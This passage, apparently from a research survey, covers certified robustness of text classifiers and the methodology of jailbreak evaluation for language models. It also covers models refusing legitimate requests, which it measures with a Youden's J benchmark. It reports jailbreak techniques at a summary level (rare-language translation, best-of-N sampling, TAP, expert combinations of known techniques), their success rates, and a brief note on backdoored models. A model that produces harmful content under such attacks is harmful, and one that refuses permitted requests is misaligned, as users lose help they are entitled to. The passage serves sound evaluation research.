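LipsLev applies to a convolutional network. This network gives each character a vector, slides a window along the text to combine neighbouring vectors, adds up the results for all positions, and weights the sum to get a score for each label. To find $G$, Abad Rocamora and colleagues follow one edit through the network:

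1. The edit adds, removes or replaces one character vector. The size of this change is at most the length of the longest vector or the largest distance between two vectors, whichever is greater.
2. A window of width $q$ covers each character in $q$ different positions, so the edit can affect $q$ outputs. Adding up the sizes of the window's $q$ sets of weights limits the total effect.
3. The last layer multiplies this by at most the size of the difference between the two labels' weights.

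The product of the three limits is $G$. In a network with ordinary training on SST-2, a set of short film reviews, $G$ was between 129 and 2,850, depending on the measure of vector size. No review received a certificate. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore trained networks that divide each layer's output by that layer's limit, which keeps $G$ at 1 or below.

The next table gives the percentage of texts that the model classified correctly under each condition. For each dataset, it shows the version of the model with the best certified result at two edits. Each result is an average over three training runs, tested on 1,000 texts, or 50 for Fake-News.

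| Dataset | No edits | One edit, all versions tried | One edit, certified | Two edits, after an attack | Two edits, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.80 | 62.07 | 38.80 | 46.47 | 13.93 |
| SST-2 | 69.69 | 45.22 | 18.69 | 26.11 | 1.83 |
| IMDB | 69.57 | 61.00 | 28.73 | 52.20 | 6.80 |
| Fake-News | 98.00 | 92.00 | 91.33 | 79.33 | 75.33 |

On AG-News, the model withstood any one edit for 62.07% of the texts, but LipsLev could prove this for only 38.80%. The proof assumes that each edit has the worst effect the weights allow, and few real edits do. For two edits, the true figure is between 13.93%, the share of texts certified, and 46.47%, the share that withstood the attack.

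The advantage is speed. Certifying an AG-News text took about 0.01 seconds, compared with 29 seconds for trying every single edit. For the much longer Fake-News articles, it took 0.014 seconds instead of 16 minutes.

Making the network certifiable lowers its accuracy. On SST-2, the certifiable version was right 63% to 67% of the time, compared with about 86% to 89% for the same kind of network with ordinary training. The method also does not carry over to today's language models, because they use transformers, which have no finite Lipschitz constant unless modified, and because most of them first group characters into larger units, which the proof doesn't cover.

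### What recent certificates cover

Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended certificates to other models and made them more flexible, but the certified set is often still defined by a number of edits. *AdaptDel (2025)* keeps the word-deletion method but makes the deletion rate adjustable. Its certificate covers every text within a given edit distance. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness? (2026)* looks for certificates that need less computation and takes its edit-distance version from Huang and colleagues.

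*Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) deals with language models that may contain a backdoor, meaning that an attacker has trained the model to give a wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appears in the text. The certificate covers insertions, deletions and substitutions of tokens (words or parts of words), as well as swaps of neighbouring tokens. Its radius is a share of the text's length, so a radius of 5% would allow ten changes in a text of 200 tokens.

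All three sets depend on the number of edits and not on meaning, so they leave out most paraphrases but can include texts with the opposite meaning.

### What the model is obliged to answer

Changing one letter turns "now worth seeing" into "not worth seeing". If a model classifies the first review as positive and has a certificate for one character edit, it must also classify the second as positive, so a correct proof guarantees a wrong answer. Certified image classifiers also showed this invariance failure, but for text it can occur at the smallest possible radius.

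Huang and colleagues note that "He loves cat" and "He hates cat" are both one word away from "He likes cat". A classifier certified against any one-word change to "He likes cat" must therefore give both sentences the same label, which is wrong for at least one of them. In *CERT-ED* they add that the sentiment of a text can depend on a single adjective, while fake news detection usually relies on features spread over the whole text. A radius of six words is therefore easier to justify for a 228-word spam message than for a film review.

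A higher certified accuracy is therefore not always better. A perfect classifier would have a radius of 0 at "now worth seeing", while a program that calls every review positive has an unlimited radius everywhere. Abad Rocamora and colleagues accidentally came close to producing such a program when they tried penalising a large $G$ during training instead of dividing by each layer's limit. With the strongest penalty, one network classified 56.2% of SST-2 reviews correctly and had certificates for 55.7%, which is also the score for always choosing the more common label. The corresponding network trained by their own method classified 62.8% correctly but had certificates for only 7.3%.

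They also found that longer texts were easier to certify. Certified AG-News texts averaged 259 characters, compared with 228 for the rest. They reason that one changed character probably matters less to the meaning of a longer text. That is plausible, but only readers can confirm it, because the proof depends on the network's weights and not on the correct labels.

### Auditing a certified set

An evaluator can find out how much of a certified set keeps its label by drawing changed texts from the set and having people label them. For a short text and one character edit, it is even possible to label everything. With 26 letters and the space, "now worth seeing" has these neighbours:

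| Edit | Different results |
|---|---|
| Substitution | 416 |
| Insertion | 443 |
| Deletion | 15 |
| Total | 874 |

At five seconds each, one person could label all the strings in about 73 minutes. Labeling a random sample of 100 would be quicker, but the sample would have only an 11% chance of including "not worth seeing". Most of the other strings are misspellings such as "now wortq seeing", so someone who checked only the sample would probably conclude that the certificate is harmless.

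The problem grows with the radius. Nearly all the texts within two word edits of a review contain two arbitrary words in arbitrary places, and readers will either ignore these or find the text unreadable. The evaluator therefore needs changes that someone might actually write, as well as a random sample:

1. Select certified texts that the model classifies correctly, and note each one's radius.
2. For each distance up to the radius, draw some changed texts at random. Separate samples are necessary because almost the whole set lies at the largest distance.
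3. Have a language model propose edits that are likely in context, and keep those within the radius.
4. Add edits chosen to change the label, such as negations, opposites and changed numbers.
5. Have readers label everything blind, and let them answer "neither" for texts that make no sense.
6. Report the results of steps 2, 3 and 4 separately, next to the certified accuracy.

For step 2, making random edits is simple but favours texts that several different edits can produce. An automaton that accepts exactly the texts within the radius can be used to avoid this bias. Huang and colleagues mention such automata as a way to count a certified set exactly. At each position, a program can count the accepted texts that continue with each possible next word and choose a word in proportion to these counts, which gives every text the same chance of being chosen. This takes a lot of computation for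 long texts and large radii.

The audit requires no further runs of the model. A certificate guarantees that the model gives the same answer throughout the set, so the model is wrong on every changed text that readers give a different label (apart from the small chance that the certificate is wrong). Suppose an evaluator takes 200 certified reviews and draws five likely edits for each. Readers give the original label to 930 of the 1,000 texts, the opposite label to 40, and neither label to 30. The model is wrong on 40 of the 970 texts that received a label, or 4.1%.

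Edits of the same review tend to succeed or fail together, so the margin of error should be based on the 200 reviews, not the 1,000 texts. The edits from step 4 can't provide an estimate of a share, because the evaluator chose them to expose problems. But each one that readers confirm proves that the radius is too large for that review. If a single edit is enough to show this, even a radius of one edit is too large, and the evaluator has to certify a narrower set for that review, such as a list of replacements that people have checked.

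## Testing language models when no distance applies

A certificate, like all the tests described earlier, starts from an input whose correct label the evaluator knows. Language models that write free text also have to meet requirements that don't refer to any particular input. For example, a developer may require that a model never explain how to build a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to break such a requirement.

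Let $M(x)$ be the model's reply to an input $x$, and let $h$ be an oracle that gives 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other. The test is then to

$$\text{find any } x \text{ with}\quad h(M(x))=1.$$

These language model tests have no original input, and therefore no distance, no budget and no label that a change must preserve. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, attribute this to the property being tested. Swapping a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog doesn't fool an image classifier, because the right answer changes with the picture. Researchers therefore limited the change so that the correct label stayed the same. Instructions for a weapon are harmful whatever request produced them, so testers have no reason to exclude any request. Gilmer and colleagues described the same freedom in 2018, using the example of a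 thief who can hold anything in front of a stolen phone's camera.

### Why success is hard to define and compare

A classifier fails when its answer differs from the correct label, but "harmful" output from a language model has no formal definition. Rando and colleagues point out that even people struggle to judge harmfulness, since a non-expert can't tell whether bomb-making instructions would work.

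How a test defines success can decide its result. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests. One attack translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data. Its success rate was 96.0% when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a language model rated how specific and convincing the replies were. The researchers read 50 of the replies from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

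Counting refusals isn't enough to judge a model's safety either. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused 46.0% of harmful requests and gave a successful harmful answer to 2.7%, so about half of its replies were neither.

Rando and colleagues also argue that attacks are harder to bound. For images, a small pixel budget at least gave every research group the same minimum requirement to test, but jailbreaks have no equivalent. It isn't clear which inputs should count as jailbreaks, because asking a model to repeat a harmful text produces harmful text without revealing a new weakness. Searching for jailbreaks is also harder to automate. People still find better ones than programs do, although programs are better at finding the worst pixel changes. Robustness to jailbreaks can't be certified either, since a proof needs a stated set of inputs to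 cover.

Companies change many leading models without notice, so two teams that test the "same" model may be testing different systems. Results also depend on the software around the model. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* reports that one automated attack succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-5.5 alone and 60% against the same model inside either of two chemistry agents. The figures come from a single run on 50 requests, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

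### How far the argument holds

Rando and colleagues consider the objection that researchers have moved from a toy problem to the real one, and that pixel budgets were only ever a stand-in for real attacks. They reply that work on real weaknesses is valuable when the harm is clear, but that scientific progress needs exactly defined problems. They mention jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length as a possible example. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, had already said that testers should specify, among other things, a limit on the number of changed tokens. They also described an existing test in which the attacker must make the model produce one particular string. A program can check exactly whether the model produced it, although success on one string is weak evidence about harm in general.

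A rule that a language model must never produce certain outputs is hard to specify, although it may seem easier than requiring correct classification. An image classifier must label guacamole as guacamole and must not label a cat as guacamole, while the rule for the language model only prohibits outputs. But nobody can list all the outputs to prohibit, because an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions. A model that refuses every request would also satisfy the rule, so the evaluator must include requests that the model should answer, and somebody has to decide which ones those are.

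The remaining objections are that layers of safeguards may reduce failures enough, and that newer models are already harder to break. The evidence on these objections is less favourable to the position paper. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that the newer one took 40 times as much expert time to jailbreak for biological misuse. Computer Weekly reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. In July 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report by the research organisation FAR.AI (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), found no technique that worked reliably against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

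"Not making any progress" is therefore too strong a description of deployed systems. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that average behaviour may have improved. Their claim about the worst case still stands, because the institute found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. Making attacks harder also doesn't prove that no successful input exists.

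The problem of comparing results looks easier to solve. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two attack success rates are comparable if they estimate the same quantity and measure it accurately. Testers have to state which harmful goals they sampled, what counts as success, what the attacker may do and how they combine repeated attempts. Testers who adopt the same definition of "harmful" can then compare their numbers, though this doesn't settle what the word should mean.

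### Changing the format and the wording

Evaluators can also keep the task fixed and vary how they present it. If the task has a known answer, this is an invariance test like those built from rules and templates. They report the spread of scores as well as the average.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recounts early work by Sclar and colleagues in which subtle changes of format moved Llama-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Such extremes are not typical. For GPT-3.5, the largest spread was 56 points, but the median over 53 tasks was 6.4. Changes in wording can also have large effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45.48 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat.

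Some of this variation came from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the questions from six benchmarks in 12 different templates. When a program compared the probabilities of the answer options, Gemma-2's accuracy on one set of science questions ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a language model read the answers and compared them with the correct ones, the standard deviation was 0.005. For mathematics, where the program could recognise equivalent expressions, both methods gave stable results.

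However, a model's average score can stay stable while its answers to individual questions change. Human annotators checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, under all 12 templates. The model was either right every time or wrong every time on 73% of the questions, but on only 52% of those in GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The models always gave their most probable output, so chance played no part. Apart from annotators' mistakes, the template decided whether the answer was right on the other 27%. Hua and colleagues take the 73% as evidence that templates matter little. That is reasonable for a benchmark average, but if a model must never do something, the 27% matters more, because an attacker needs only one wording that works.

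Published questions may also be easier than reworded ones. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that most models scored lower on paraphrases than on the originals. Perhaps the models had seen the originals in training.

Free text has no correct answer to compare with, so an evaluator can't say which wording of the prompt gives the true score. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures novelty in model outputs, repeated its test with five rewordings of the prompt. Mistral Large 4's score shifted the most of any model. It was 5.16 with the original prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with the rewordings, so running only the original would have given its lowest score.

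*EvalSafetyGap* treats the effect of format on safety scores as a concern that still needs testing, because its evidence comes from tests of ability. It asks evaluators to publish the exact template, the text generation settings, the order of items, the number of variants and the rule for combining scores. Testing several variants shows how much a result depends on arbitrary choices, but not how the model would fare against someone searching for wording that makes it fail.

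### Limiting the attacker's effort

When nothing limits how far an attacker may change an input, an evaluator can still limit how much effort the attacker spends. This limit resembles the radius in bytes for malware, which also measured effort.

The simplest unit is the number of attempts. Small chances add up over repeated attempts, as they do for a judge's mistakes. If a model gives a harmful reply to a request 1% of the time, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 90 independent attempts is $1-0.99^{90}$, or about 60%. The average success rate for one attempt doesn't determine the rate for many. Suppose model A always complies with one in five harmful requests and never with the others, while model B complies with each request 20% of the time. Both have a success rate of 20% for one attempt. With 50 attempts per request, model A's rate is still 20%, while model B's is almost 100%.

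Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect in Llama 2. Making the model's output more random left the average success rate of a single attempt at about 0.2 across most settings, but raised the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts. They also re-examined a published comparison in which one attack scored 0.89 and another 0.31. The first had 392 replies to choose from for each request, and the second had one.

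Repetition alone can look like a powerful attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2-7B. Their stricter judge flagged no harmful answers when they sampled one reply per request, but flagged at least one for half of the requests when they sampled 100. Some of these may be the judge's mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who reports the best of many attempts also report the result of repetition alone.

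The number of attempts can reverse the ranking of attacks. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks on Llama-3.1-8B at equal numbers of calls to the model. TAP uses another language model to improve its requests, while Best-of-N makes small random changes.

| Calls allowed per request | TAP | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.5% | 43.5% |
| 100 | 91.5% | 96.0% |

He and colleagues count an attack's calls to the target model because every attack needs them, anyone can count them, and companies may block accounts that send many suspicious requests. But this count omits work the attacker does elsewhere. For example, the attack that needed the fewest calls to the target made many calls to its own helper model. He and colleagues report the helper calls separately and publish the success rate at every call budget instead of choosing one.

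Attacks also have settings that can change their success rate. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes reporting how far the success rate under the best setting exceeds the average across settings, and the share of requests that succeed under at least one setting. That share is closer to what a persistent attacker would achieve, although it grows as the tester tries more settings.

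Measuring effort in money or expert time captures more kinds of work than counting calls, but the results are harder to reproduce because they depend on the attacker's tools and skill. An institute's experts also learn from each model they test, so if the same people tested both models, the 40-fold increase may understate how much harder the later one was to break. However, that figure applies to one pair of models and one kind of misuse, and the institute reports increases only for certain models and categories.

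### Expert testers and curated requests

Timm and colleagues compared an expert's choices with random search. They built jailbreaks by combining techniques from a set of 67 known ones. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester specified 500 more. They called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

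| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 by the expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. Random search is easy to repeat and gives a rate with a margin of error, but it can greatly understate what a skilled person would achieve. Experts prove that a weakness exists when they succeed, but if they fail, the result depends on who they were and how long they tried.

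A curated test set requires no search, but its value depends on whether its requests are actually harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study and found questions such as how the subscription model of adult websites works. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged one to be a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. A model that answers the harmless requests is wrongly counted as unsafe.

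The set should also include requests that the model ought to answer. *RefusalBench* (2026), which uses prompts about biological research, scores models by Youden's $J$:

$$J=\text{share of harmful requests refused}-\text{share of legitimate requests refused}.$$

A model that refuses everything has a $J$ of 0, as does one that refuses nothing. Kimi K2.6 refused most often but had a $J$ close to 0. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and had a higher $J$. Ranking these models by refusals alone would have put them in the wrong order. $J$ applies only to the prompts in the set, as they are worded.

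### What to report

The same five items describe a test of any sequence model, whether it classifies binary strings, transcribes speech or writes free text. The right-hand column lists them for the evaluation by Timm and colleagues.

| Item | What to state | *AI Security Leaderboard* |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | who or what decides the correct label, or whether an output is harmful | GPT-5.4-mini rates whether a reply complies, is relevant and contains the harmful details listed for that request; all three ratings must pass |
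| Perturbation set | every input the test allows | 360 harmful requests, presented in 1,500 fixed ways |
| Budget | its size, the reason for it and how repeated attempts count | 1,000 random and 500 expert combinations; three rounds with 8, 24 and 72 requests per area, because running everything would cost too much |
| Measured validity | how often people confirm the labels, and on which sample | outside experts reviewed 180 requests; on 600 replies, the ratings agreed with people in 89.0% of cases, missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failures |
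| Outside the test | changes, attackers and uses it does not cover | attacks that adapt to the model's replies, agents with tools, other kinds of harm, and whether harmful instructions are accurate |

If a test used a distance, the evaluator would justify the budget by showing that people still give the changed inputs their original labels. In language model tests without a distance, a harmful request takes the place of the original input, but the budget limits only the number of tries.

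Filling in the list makes the zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol easier to interpret. The 600 replies came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and three older models, so nobody measured how accurate the ratings are for these two models. The 89.0% agreement with human labels is also somewhat inflated, because Timm and colleagues had people recheck every case where the ratings and labels disagreed but not the cases where they agreed. Such a review can only raise the agreement.

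The missed successes matter more, because they make the 75% threshold stricter than it looks. If the ratings miss 23.6% of successes regardless of technique, a combination must really work on about 98% of requests to average 75%. In biology they missed 33%, so even a combination that always worked would average only 67%. The miss rate probably varies between techniques, since ten of the expert's combinations counted as universal in biology for Grok 4.3. Still, a combination that works on half of all requests would be useful to an attacker and would not appear in the results.

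Zero successes in 1,000 random draws is also consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so 300,000 universal ones could exist even though the random search found none. The expert's 500 combinations are stronger evidence, because they succeeded 12 times as often as random ones against Grok 4.5 but never against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.
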